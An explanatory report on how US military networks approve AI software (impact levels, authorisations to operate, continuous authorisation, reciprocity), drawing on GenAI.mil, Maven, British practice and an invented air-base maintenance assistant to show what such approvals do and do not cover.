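# Assurance and reliability requirements for AI software on military networks

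## The software, the networks and the people who approve it

Armed forces run their software on networks they own and guard, and an official must approve a new program before it goes onto one. Assurance and reliability requirements govern that approval by setting out what a supplier has to show, who checks it, and who is responsible for the result. The rules developed around ordinary software, which normally does the same thing when given the same input. They now also have to cover programs built on trained models, whose output nobody can fully predict, and programs that such models helped to write. Most of the public record comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) made commercial chatbots available to some three million people in less than a year. The United Kingdom is the main comparison.

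### Three kinds of software

"Military AI software" can mean an AI tool that the department rents as a service, such as ChatGPT Mil, the military version of OpenAI's chatbot. The model runs in a data centre, and people use it through a web page. The department doesn't hold a copy of the model, so it depends on the supplier to say what the model is and when it changes.

A model can also be part of a larger application, where users may hardly notice it. The best-known military case is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data-analysis and targeting application. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department had replaced the models inside Maven months earlier while the application stayed in service. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than the old model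 and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Michael was praising his own decision, but his account shows that changing the model changes what users get from an application, even when its name and screens stay the same.

AI-assisted software is a separate case because the finished product need not contain a model. A programmer might ask a model for a routine that converts sensor readings from one format to another, then read the result, correct it and add it to the program. The code behaves like any other, and a tester can inspect every line. Its history remains in doubt, particularly whether anybody understood the code before accepting it.

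The boundaries between systems can change. GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, used to be a separate application. In June 2026 the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the department's main AI programmes, moved GAMECHANGER's search functions into the department's general chatbot portal (CDAO, 2026). The task is the same, but users now do it through a different system with other suppliers.

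### Networks and impact levels

A base network is the cabling, wireless links, servers and user accounts that connect the computers on one military site. It carries email, personnel records, supply requests and sometimes readings from boilers and door motors. It connects to other sites through gateways that the department controls.

Military networks are separated by the classification of the data they carry. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) provides the department's shared communications, and its *Network Services*, an archived catalogue page, lists NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified data, SIPRNet for secret data and JWICS for top-secret data. The intelligence agencies were the first users of JWICS, according to the Department of War's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*. A document can pass between these networks only through a controlled transfer. A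 chatbot on NIPRNet therefore cannot read a file on SIPRNet, so the department, which wants the same chatbot on both networks, has to install and approve it on each. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September 2026 that frontier models, the most capable on the market, would spread to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, which have even tighter entry rules (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

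Cloud services, which are computing that a customer rents in somebody else's data centre, have a grading of their own. The impact level of a service fixes how sensitive the data in it may be. Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security*, a consultancy's guide, lists the four:

- Level 2 covers public or non-critical information.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information.
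- Level 5 covers more sensitive controlled unclassified information, and national security systems (broadly, those used for intelligence, command or weapons).
- Level 6 covers classified information up to secret.

There is no level 1, because harmless public data needs no grade, and level 3 is now part of level 4. Controlled unclassified information is material that law or policy restricts even though it is not secret. Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026) gives personnel files, acquisition data and export-controlled technical data as examples. The scale does not cover top-secret work, because DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) leaves anything above secret to other policies.

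To earn a level, a supplier sends DISA documents describing how its service meets the requirements, which build on FedRAMP, the US government-wide scheme for vetting cloud services. If the evidence is good enough, DISA grants a provisional authorisation. Microsoft tells its customers that this saves each agency from running a full approval by itself. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* ties its level 5 status to particular products, and requires customers to buy a particular configuration and grade of support. A level therefore applies to a service set up in a certain way rather than to a company, and it does not measure whether a model's answers are right.

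### GenAI.mil

The largest test of these arrangements is GenAI.mil, the department's portal offering staff commercial chatbots. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Lopez (2025) reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* that the invitation arrived as a pop-up window, which some employees took for a cybersecurity exercise until they saw posters and an email from the defence secretary confirming it was real. Only people on the unclassified network who hold a common access card, the department's chip-based identity card, can use the portal.

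ChatGPT took longer. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February. In June the company expected to go live in early July, but the tool did not appear until 31 August. During those months, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), engineers had to build an environment separate from the commercial product, find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model would draw on and anticipate users' requests. While DISA builds such an environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. A former official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous".

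Grok joined on the same day. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) reported that all three products had cleared level 5; a dispute with the department had kept out a fourth, Anthropic's Claude. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, ChatGPT Mil keeps its data inside its own environment and does not use it to train models. The intended work is paperwork for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials from OpenAI and the department told Nextgov that they did not want the portal's models used for combat.

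Uptake of GenAI.mil has been fast. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported a million users after two months, the CDAO counted 1.6 million in June, and by the end of August the official figure was 1.7 million. Mazol repeated the 1.7 million on 22 September and added that about half a million people used the tools nearly every day. Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a top official's higher figure. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total to date, so one of the counts is wrong or out of date. It is more likely to be Mazol's, since the department had published the same number three weeks earlier.

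None of these figures measures quality. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that it was still unclear whether the resulting work was any good. The department's own evidence of quality is thin. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, told a conference in April that a short-handed team had used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress. He called it their best in five years, but he did not name the report and doubted that there would be hard metrics for all the gains (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026).

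Users also run into limits. One official told Vincent in September that a private Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil had no programming interface through which other software could call the models, could not work inside an email inbox, and did not let the official build agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps. The last complaint is odd, because Glassman had put the number of agents on the platform at 100,000 by April. Perhaps those agents stay inside the portal, and the official wanted some that could reach mail and other systems. The difference matters to anybody who has to approve the software, because a chatbot can do damage only if a person acts on its text, whereas an agent with access to other systems can do damage directly.

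### Who does what

The *programme manager* wants the tool and runs the project. DISA's guide calls this person the "mission owner" and makes them responsible for choosing a cloud service that already holds a provisional authorisation at a level suited to the data.

The *supplier* builds the tool. When it sells a finished application as a service, it also secures nearly everything, including the hardware, operating system and application, while the programme manager sets the policy for using the application. If the department rents only computing power, it does most of that security work itself. DISA requires a written service agreement specifying who secures what. Under every arrangement, the department remains responsible for protecting data it cannot release to the public.

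An *authorising official* accepts and signs for the security risk that remains. Some risk always remains, and DISA does not guarantee that a system with every recommended setting in place is completely secure. If a project leaves out a setting, the authorising official must approve the resulting risk.

*Independent testers* check the other parties' claims. They are useful because they have no stake in the result, whereas a programme manager wants to field the tool and a supplier wants to sell it. In the GenAI.mil work, the NSA independently checked security. Testing whether a tool does its job well is a separate task, often done by a different organisation.

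The *user* comes last, and sees the output and decides what to do with it. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggested that staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion" from the three chatbots. This helps less when the models agree than when they disagree, because models that learned from much the same text can make the same mistake.

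### Security, safety, reliability and assurance

Officials and suppliers often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and much confusion follows.

Security protects a system and its data from people who would steal, alter or block them. A system that keeps users' questions confidential can still answer them wrongly. GenAI.mil has been through months of security work and holds level 5, but Gemini's page carries a reminder to double-check everything Gemini produces.

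Reliability is the probability that a system performs its task correctly, under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of uses. The chatbot that the frustrated official used at home may well have been reliable for that official's tasks, but it was a commercial model, and department rules keep controlled unclassified information off commercial models.

Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. For example, a fault predictor on an unlocked laptop in a training room is unreliable because it predicts badly and insecure because anybody can tamper with it, but it is still safe because it controls no equipment and nobody acts on its output.

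Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property. A tool can be reliable without anyone having assurance of it, because nobody has tested it. Evidence for one property can also be mistaken for evidence of another. A Department of War release from February 2026, reproduced in JBizNews' *War Department to partner with OpenAI to integrate ChatGPT into GenAI.mil*, offered GenAI.mil's "100% uptime" as proof of its reliability. Uptime records are good evidence that a service is available, but not that its answers are correct. The launch announcement, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), went further and said that checking answers against Google Search ensured reliable output. Looking things up does tend to reduce invented answers, but the announcement gave no error rate, so it did not provide assurance that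 the output was reliable.

### An invented air base

The following case is made up but plausible. An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that military logisticians might use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes GenAI.mil training at a real air base, whose commander hopes AI will help prepare aircraft.

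The invented base has 300 buildings, with sensors on their boilers, chillers, hangar doors and fire pumps. The base wants an assistant that reads the sensor data and maintenance records and drafts work orders. The assistant combines all three kinds of software. A fault predictor inside the base's maintenance application flags unusual readings. A language model, rented as a cloud service, turns each flag into a draft work order. A contractor used an AI model to help write the code that connects the two. The assistant runs on the unclassified network, but its records show which hangars have broken fire protection, so the programme manager treats them as controlled unclassified information and looks for a level 5 service. A planner in the engineering squadron reads every draft and approves, corrects or rejects it before a technician sets out.

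One morning, vibration rises on a pump that feeds a hangar's sprinklers. The assistant finds two earlier repairs in the records and drafts an order to shut the pump down for four hours and replace a bearing. If all goes well, this saves the planner half an hour. But an intruder could have altered the readings to get the sprinklers turned off. The model could have confused the pump with an identical one in the next hangar, and a busy planner could have missed the mistake. The joining code could contain a component that nobody on the base has heard of, written by someone nobody can identify. In two years, the supplier could replace the model with one that drafts differently, after the contractor who understood the system has left.

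Before the base switches the assistant on, its officials need to know whether the assistant is secure, whether it works, where it comes from and whether it will keep working.

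## What an authorisation to operate decides

The base can't switch the assistant on until an official signs an authorisation to operate (ATO), because the department's organisations may run only systems with a current ATO. *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) quotes the Air Force's definition of an ATO as a senior official's explicit acceptance of the risk that running a system poses to the mission, the organisation's assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The official accepts that risk on the basis of an agreed set of security controls, the safeguards the system must have.

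### One system for one mission

An ATO approves a whole system rather than a product. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the process evaluates people, procedures and technology together, in one system serving one mission. On the air base, the official is judging the software, the planner who reads every draft, and the rule that no technician sets out until the planner approves. If the base later lets orders go straight to technicians, the risk changes even though the code is the same, and nobody has accepted the new risk.

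A cloud service's provisional authorisation does not cover the mission of a programme that uses it, and neither does a place on an approved software list or another programme's ATO. According to Carroll, programme managers and contractors commonly believe otherwise. A second base that wants the same assistant for its fuel depot needs its own ATO, because different people will use it in different ways.

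Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), the instruction that governs the process, a system's components and outside services go through a security assessment but need no authorisation to operate of their own. The official therefore authorises the assistant that uses the language model, not the model itself.

### Who may sign

The legal basis is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, or FISMA. Congress passed the first version in 2002 and amended and renamed it in 2014, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD’s FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025). The act makes senior officials in each agency responsible for protecting its information and systems, and for assessing how much harm a breach could do. It also requires an independent review every year, which at the DoD falls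 to the inspector general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards, and agencies follow the Risk Management Framework to comply.

Responsibility starts with the head of the agency and its chief information officer (CIO), who delegates authority to the armed services and commands. They appoint authorising officials for particular missions or technologies. Under the department's instruction, an authorising official must work for the government and have expertise in the technology. The official may hand other tasks to a deputy, but not the authorisation decision.

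A contractor may therefore assess a system, for example by testing whether a firewall works, but may not accept its risk. Accepting the risk means deciding on the public's behalf that the mission is worth the remaining danger, and FISMA holds the agency answerable for that decision. A paid assessor who could also authorise the system would have an obvious reason to please the customer.

Some systems need two ATOs. Raw intelligence usually counts as sensitive compartmented information, a category with extra restrictions that protect the sources and methods behind it. The department's CIO has no authority over the intelligence agencies' interest in that data, so a system that holds it also needs an ATO from the intelligence side, where authority comes from the CIO of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Carroll's running example, an invented AI drone swarm that draws on raw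 intelligence, needs both. A few military officials hold authority from both CIOs, but they still have to follow both sets of rules. The base's assistant reads boiler sensors and repair records, so it doesn't need the second ATO.

### The assistant goes through the framework

The framework has seven steps. The Department of War (2025) announced a new construct for managing cyber risk in September 2025, but its list of current policies still includes the framework's instruction.

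Before any of the steps, the programme manager has to find an authorising official, which can be hard. In Carroll's example, which is close to the base's own case, a system that monitors facilities on an Air Force base could fall under the civil engineering official, the security forces official or both, depending on who uses it. If engineers use the hangar-door sensors to schedule repairs, the assistant seems to fall under the civil engineering official. If guards start using the same sensors to spot intruders, the security forces official has a claim too. The Air Force department alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials, and there is no central directory of them. Programmes therefore ask around, and some go "authorising official shopping", looking for officials who have time and seem to demand the least.

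The first step, *prepare*, has 18 tasks. The organisation names the people responsible, states how much risk it will tolerate and identifies controls that its systems can share. The authorising official sets the authorisation boundary, which defines what counts as the system. On the base, the boundary could include the whole maintenance application or only the new parts. If the application already has an ATO, including only the new parts saves work, but then the sensor readings come from outside the boundary and somebody has to secure the connection.

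Next the programme manager has to *categorise* the assistant by the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Porchia and Finkenstadt give the possible ratings as low, moderate and high. The fire-protection records might rate moderate for confidentiality. Integrity might rate higher, because false readings could shut down a sprinkler pump. Availability would probably rate low, because planners can write work orders by hand for a day.

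This step also involves judging whether the assistant is a national security system, which would move it from impact level 4 to the more demanding and expensive level 5. The definition includes systems used in the "direct fulfillment" of military missions. A maintenance assistant seems too minor to qualify, though a commander might argue that missions depend on aircraft maintenance. Carroll observes that commanders tend to think their own systems critical, and experienced programme managers warn that moving up a level halfway through is far more disruptive than starting there. Many programmes choose level 5 as a precaution, whether or not they need it.

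The programme manager must then *select* controls. NIST expects organisations to tailor its catalogue of more than 1,000 controls to their mission. For most military and intelligence systems, several hundred apply. Some are technical, such as a login that requires an access card. Others are written procedures, such as a rule for closing accounts when people leave.

The base does not have to build all of this itself. Carroll reports that shared platforms, which are computing environments the government has already assessed and authorised, can satisfy more than 80% of the required controls for an application designed to run on them. If the assistant needed 400 controls, fewer than 80 would remain for the programme. A platform would probably cover a smaller share of the base's controls, because the base is connecting an existing maintenance application to a rented model instead of writing a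 new application for the platform.

In the *implement* step, the programme manager and the contractor put the controls in place and collect evidence for each one, such as automated scan results and access policies. The authorising official then chooses someone sufficiently independent of the project to *assess* the controls. This assessor checks that each one is in place, works as intended and has the desired effect. If the assessor finds that the contractor who wrote the joining code has left but still has a working account, the programme manager closes the account. Problems that take longer to fix go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists the promised repairs and their dates.

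The authorising official now decides whether to *authorise* the system, using a package that contains the security plan, the assessment report and the list of promised repairs. A decision document completes the package. The official may grant an ATO, grant one with conditions, allow testing only, or refuse. A sensible condition for the base would be that the assistant may draft orders but never send them. If the remaining risk is high or very high, the service's CIO must review the case before the official grants an ATO.

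The last step, *monitor*, continues until the base retires the assistant. The programme manager tracks changes and oversees reviews at least once a year, and the official can revoke the ATO at any time. According to Porchia and Finkenstadt, an Air Force ATO otherwise lasts three years unless the system or the threat changes significantly. A programme with only one year of funding may get only a one-year ATO, because nobody can promise that it will still be paying for security after that. This process is poorly suited to software that changes every week, so the department has introduced continuous authorisation.

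### How long it takes

Nobody knows how long an ATO takes on average. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline figures and found none for the whole process or for any stage. The study therefore relies on government documents, academic papers, congressional testimony, news reports and the accounts of authorising officials, programme managers and contractors. This evidence can show how delays arise but not how many months each cause adds, and Carroll does not claim otherwise.

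Accounts of how long an ATO takes differ partly because people count from different starting points. Suppose a programme signs its contract in January, learns in September what the authorising official wants, submits a complete package the following March and gets its ATO in June. The programme manager, counting from the contract, can correctly say that it took 17 months. The contractor can just as correctly say nine, counting from clear requirements, and the official three, counting from the complete package.

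The closest the study comes to a measurement is an internal survey by an unnamed cybersecurity firm that has carried out such assessments since 2016. The survey covered only 20 projects, and the longest took 36 months, which was not typical. More than half the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to a portal, and unclear or inaccessible expectations were cited as one cause of delay in those that took over a year. These causes are more informative than the maximum because they match what practitioners told Carroll. Authorising officials often care most about a subset of controls that they haven't written down. Some keep their forms on internal portals that outsiders can't open, and some offices restrict even blank templates as controlled unclassified information.

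From this Carroll concludes that newcomers seeking their first ATO lose a disproportionate share of time in the early stages, when they have to find an official, get into portals, learn the requirements, and settle the category and the controls. That seems likely, although Carroll's breakdown of the timeline is illustrative. It would also explain why suppliers still complain while officials announce record times. "ATO in a day" usually describes a programme that already has an official, a platform and automated evidence. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army's Project Gatekeeper went live in October 2026. That project is at least intended to help vendors.

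### Compliance theatre

Carroll's harshest criticism is that the process often produces "compliance theater", in which people complete checklists but nobody has identified or understood the risks.

The evidence in a package describes the system as it was when the package was written, and may be wrong by the time anyone reviews it. Katie Arrington, then the department's acting CIO, compared an ATO to a snapshot of software that changes with every patch.

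Few people can judge the evidence well, because an assessor needs to understand attacks, the software and the mission. Some assessors ask for documents about physical hardware when the system runs in the cloud. A trained model is even harder to assess, because its weaknesses may lie in its training data, and knowing how to complete a compliance package does not help an assessor find them.

Authorising officials answer for breaches but not for delays, so asking for another document is safer for them than approving a system quickly. An official may also oversee hundreds of systems with a handful of staff.

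Officials who lack the time and knowledge to judge a system's security will judge the completeness of its paperwork instead. They will then approve a package that looks right more easily than one that doesn't, whether or not the system is secure. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the department, also found that producing the framework's core documents had become an exercise in compliance rather than performance, with significant delays and higher costs.

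The premises are believable, but the conclusion follows only for some risks. Many controls, such as closing the departed contractor's account, work whether or not the assessor understands AI. Carroll also does not compare breaches in systems that had thorough assessments with breaches in systems that had shallow ones, and without that comparison he cannot show that the paperwork adds little security. The argument does show that an ATO is weak evidence about new kinds of risk, where a familiar checklist helps least.

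Carroll also overstates the case in saying that military instructions do not formally recognise the operational user. The framework's instruction provides for a user representative on each system to speak for users' operational needs, though the representative may be ignored in practice.

### Why the programme manager doesn't sign

The department deliberately does not let the person who needs a system approve it, although that would be the obvious way to reduce delay. Its CIO has authority over cybersecurity and a separate under secretary has authority over acquisition, so that cost and schedule cannot override security.

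Programme managers should not sign their own authorisations, because their superiors reward visible capability delivered on time and within budget, and successful security is rarely visible. If the base's programme manager could sign, the assistant would probably go live on the planned date with known vulnerabilities unfixed, and everybody else on the network would share the risk. The signature is also the authorising official's main leverage. In Carroll's drone example, the official wants every control in place at the start, which is rigid but reflects a reasonable fear that the programme will do no more security work once it has its ATO.

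Carroll also wants to keep the check. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended skipping compliance before authorisation altogether. Carroll objects that a financial penalty can't undo the damage if an unassessed system compromises sensitive data.

Delay can also do harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software had caused civilian deaths, and who recalled that fixes for known faults sat unused while awaiting an ATO. This is one person's belief, given without enough detail to check, but leaving known faults unpatched is clearly dangerous, and the official who holds up a patch isn't held responsible for that danger.

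An independent official could be held accountable for delay without the decision passing to the programme manager. The framework partly supports this, as organisations are to draw authorising officials from senior mission or business leaders and not only from the CIO's staff. But the duties it lists for their annual evaluations are managing and reducing cyber risk and completing their work, with no mention of speed. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress has since added deadlines and required written justifications for delay. That seems better than giving programme managers the decision, provided that officials don't meet the deadlines by reviewing systems less thoroughly.

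### Why one approval rarely serves twice

Under reciprocity, one authority accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it, which should remove much of the work. If an Air Force official has already examined the assistant, an Army base could reuse the findings and check only what differs. Department policy has called for this for years.

Practice has lagged behind policy. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity Within the Risk Management* (2021) found that two of the four organisations it examined, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Defense Human Resources Activity, had not used reciprocity. Officials at the logistics agency had not made their records available because they had decided that their systems were unique and of no interest to others. The department's CIO had no process for checking whether organisations followed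 the policy. Both organisations took corrective action during the audit.

In May 2024 the deputy secretary gave officials firmer instructions. The Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024) directed them to reuse one another's testing except where the risk was too great, and to take disputes that their own CIOs couldn't settle to the department's CIO. Two years later, Carroll still found reciprocity failing. Officials want different controls and paperwork even for similar systems. Programmes can't search one another's records, so they may not know that a usable assessment exists, and if they find one, the original official has to approve access by hand. The second official must then work out which findings still apply, and gains nothing from doing so. Many programmes give up and start a new package, uploading the old documents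 again.

In a stronger version, a department-wide risk committee can accept a system's risk on behalf of everyone, and a receiving organisation may not then refuse to deploy it. This suits a system meant for the whole department better than an assistant built for one base's boilers.

More trust between officials would not always help. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements When Using Commercial Cloud* (2023) examined five military systems that ran on commercial clouds. Each cloud service was authorised at the right impact level. But all five authorising officials assumed that this authorisation was enough, and none had reviewed all the required documents, which listed known risks that could affect their own systems. So the department repeats some assessments that it could reuse, and in these cases it reused others without reviewing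 them fully. The shortage of time and expertise plausibly causes both failures, and an order to accept more approvals would fix only the repetition.

### What the signature leaves out

An ATO does not certify that a tool's answers are right. The framework's instruction leaves user and functionality testing to a separate instruction on test and evaluation. "Integrity" here means that nobody has altered or destroyed the information without permission, not that the information is correct.

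Suppose the assistant mixes up the two identical sprinkler pumps. No intruder has touched the readings, no data has leaked and every login was legitimate. All the controls have worked and the authorisation to operate is still valid, but a technician will turn off the wrong sprinklers if the planner misses the mistake. The base has to test the assistant on pumps to learn how often it makes this mistake.

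## Authorising software that keeps changing

A three-year ATO suits software that changes little in that time, but the base's assistant will change more than that. Suppose that a month after launch the contractor finds that the joining code treats one chiller's Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. The repair takes ten minutes, but a significant change may have to go back to the authorising official, and Carroll notes that nobody has defined "significant" precisely. The programme manager can install the repair and hope the official agrees that it was minor, or leave the error in place until the official's staff have time to review the repair. The department introduced continuous authorisation to spare programme managers that choice.

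### What continuous authorisation allows

The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* (2024) contains the rules for continuous authorisation. (DevSecOps means that developers, security staff and operators work as one team with shared automated tools.) An organisation with this authorisation may keep assessing and installing new parts of a system, provided that each part stays inside the authorisation boundary and within risk limits agreed in advance. The team then releases each version itself.

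The Department of Defense memo *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) set the department-wide terms for continuous authorisation, which has no expiry date, unlike a time-limited authorisation to operate (ATO). It lasts for as long as live monitoring shows that the system is secure enough. It supplements an ordinary ATO and changes only the rules for renewing it, so a team can't apply without a current ATO that is free of findings rated high or very high. The authorising official submits the case to the department's chief information security officer, who decides whether to approve it.

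The development pipeline makes this workable. It is the automated sequence that turns a programmer's change into installed software. When the contractor submits the chiller repair, the pipeline builds the program and lists its components. It scans the code for known kinds of flaw, then runs the program and probes it for weaknesses. Control gates stop any version whose results fall outside the agreed limits. Applicants must explain and demonstrate what opens and closes each gate. If the repair passes every gate, it can be installed at the base that afternoon without any official having read it.

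Live monitoring then replaces the periodic review. Automated checks can run every minute, while people might check written procedures once a year. Qualified outsiders must also try to break into the system every year. If monitoring shows a problem beyond the agreed thresholds, the chief information security officer may revoke the continuous authorisation. The system can then return to its original ATO if the official who granted it approves.

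The criteria set three conditions. *Continuous monitoring* means the team tracks the security controls on a dashboard that the authorising official can see. *Active cyber defence* means detecting and countering attacks in real time or close to it; the memo says that scanning and patching are not enough. A *secure software supply chain* means building the software on a platform that follows an approved design and keeping a list of the components in every product. Assessors check the platform and the team's procedures and training against all three.

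Without an expiry date, an authorisation depends heavily on monitoring, which has a poor record. Carroll writes that monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014 and is still among the least consistently performed parts of the framework. An expiry date is crude, but it forces somebody to look at the system again. If a team gives up the date and its dashboard misses a problem, only the yearly break-in test is left to catch it.

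### What Kessel Run did

The Air Force's software unit Kessel Run had the first continuous authorisation. Rise8's *History* dates it to 18 April 2018, when the authorising official, Lauren Knausenberger, approved it in a memo. The first applications to use it, Raven and Marauder, ran on the secret network. Bryon Kroger, who led the team, coined the term and later founded Rise8.

Accounts differ on what Knausenberger approved. Carroll writes that the Air Force authorised the pipeline instead of fixed snapshots of the software. Rise8 describes a more demanding arrangement, in which Kessel Run could produce a complete, current authorisation package for every release, so the team still assessed the controls each time, but much faster. Under that arrangement, the evidence covers the software that is running. If the official approves only the pipeline and the people, the evidence covers only them,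 and everyone has to trust the software they produce.

Rise8, Kroger's company, complains that many later programmes got the freedom to release continuously without doing the assessment work, and calls the result "Shadow ATO". It names no programmes and has an interest in promoting its own method. Still, there seems to be confusion about what continuous authorisation means. Rise8's *cATO Manifesto* finds little agreement on the definition, and the department's criteria require evidence about each product as well as the factory.

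*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a newer instruction from the Department of War in force since 8 September, goes further and tells organisations to treat pipelines as critical infrastructure and to authorise, monitor and protect them accordingly. It also says automation supplies only part of the evidence, so independent government testers must still attack the software from time to time.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

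The widest reform is the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the Department of War announced in September 2025. It has five phases. Teams *design* security in from the outset, *build* the system, and *test* it under stress before full operation. Automated monitoring starts when they *onboard* the system to the network and continues through *operations*, with dashboards and alerts. The construct's ten tenets are automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring and authorisation, DevSecOps, cyber survivability (continuing to operate under attack), training, shared services, operationalisation (giving stakeholders a near-real-time view of risk), reciprocity, and assessments based on real threats.

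Much of that was already policy. The tenet on critical controls could make the most difference, because under it some of the several hundred controls matter more than others. An official who accepted it could approve the assistant once the important controls worked and leave the rest for later.

The construct did not immediately replace the old process. Sivesind's *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* (2025) described it as the framework's replacement, but warned that many existing tools could not yet support it and that the department might lack enough skilled staff. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reported that in 2026 Kirsten Davies, the department's CIO, was still describing an overhaul in progress. Carroll said in August that it was too early to assess the results.

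Section 1521 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 instead changes what happens when officials are slow. According to Carroll, it includes mandatory timelines, a faster review and an appeal for delayed applications, written reasons for delay, and twice-yearly reports to Congress on approvals and refusals. Those reports could supply the figures on ATOs that Carroll couldn't find. Carroll considers this the only reform that directly changes officials' incentives, but leaves open whether the department will apply it rigorously.

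The act's reach is also limited. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, describes the timelines as covering cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications. That description fits the assistant's language model, but may not fit the maintenance application if it runs on a server in the engineering squadron's building. AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, also mentions a faster review for "software and hardware products" under the act, so a programme outside the cloud might get some help.

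The Software Fast Track initiative was meant to shorten the review. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate*, Katie Arrington, then acting CIO, said in April 2025 that AI tools would radically shorten a process that took months or years, and in May that the work would begin in June. Suppliers would submit lists of their components and an outside assessment, which the tools would check instead of a person. Carroll's survey of military reforms, published more than a year later, does not discuss the initiative.

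Since 23 October 2026, the Army's Project Gatekeeper has let suppliers submit code to the Army's own pipeline, test it in an isolated environment and see what needs fixing before they bid for a contract. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting CIO, wants companies to get a green check mark within minutes. For now, Mitchell reports, users need a common access card, which newcomers are unlikely to have. The Army plans to admit the wider public through Login.gov, the government's general sign-in service. A green check mark would show that the code had passed the Army's tests, but it would not be an ATO.

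Carroll's main finding about the reforms is that they mostly speed up updates to systems that are already authorised and do little to shorten the early stages, where newcomers lose so much time. This finding rests on practitioners' accounts, but it also follows from the rules, since a system must already have an ATO to get a continuous authorisation. Gatekeeper, which opened after Carroll's study appeared, is a partial exception because newcomers learn from it early what is wrong with their code.

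Staying inside also costs money. The Department of Defense has acknowledged that its software factories, the organisations that run these pipelines, lack consistent funding, and that this limits their expansion. One assistant on one base could hardly justify its own factory, so the contractor would have to use somebody else's.

### Britain drops the certificate

Britain's Ministry of Defence has gone further and set out to abandon one-off accreditation, in which an accreditor outside the project examined a system and approved it for a period. In 2023 it began replacing this with a policy called Secure by Design. The senior official responsible for a programme and the team delivering it now answer for its security from the first design until the system is retired. Specialists advise and challenge them, but the team no longer has to wait for a certificate.

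Both countries are trying to move away from point-in-time authorisation, but they differ on who accepts the risk. The US department keeps that decision away from the programme manager. Britain gives it to the programme's own leadership, on the view that people take security more seriously when they can't blame someone else's approval. The British approach would get the chiller repaired quickly, but it would also let an owner under pressure launch the assistant with known flaws, unless specialists who object can take the matter higher. The American approach seems safer on a shared network, where one programme's bad decision exposes everyone else.

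### The model changes and the code does not

Suppose the supplier replaces the language model behind the assistant, but the web address the assistant calls and all the contractor's code stay the same. The department has already done something similar on a larger scale in Maven, where it replaced the models and kept the application.

The pipeline probably wouldn't detect the new model, because it starts when a programmer submits a change, and nobody has. Even if the contractor ran it every night, the scans would find the same code and components. The security tests listed in the department's criteria include code review, scans of the running program and attempts to break in. An attempted break-in might reveal that the new model is easier to trick, but none of these tests would check whether it can tell two identical sprinkler pumps apart. Live monitoring wouldn't help much either, because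 the logins and network traffic would look normal.

The planner might be the first to notice that something has changed, for example if they used to reject four drafts in a hundred and now reject nine. But the rejection rate rises only after bad drafts have reached the planner, and it reflects only the mistakes that the planner catches.

The base should treat the swap as "significant", although an authorising official could argue that worse answers are not the official's concern because an ATO never certified the assistant's answers. The official accepted the risk partly because a planner reads every draft, but more mistakes will get past the planner if the new model makes more of them. For example, a planner who catches nine mistakes in ten would miss one a month if the model made 10, and three a month if it made 30.

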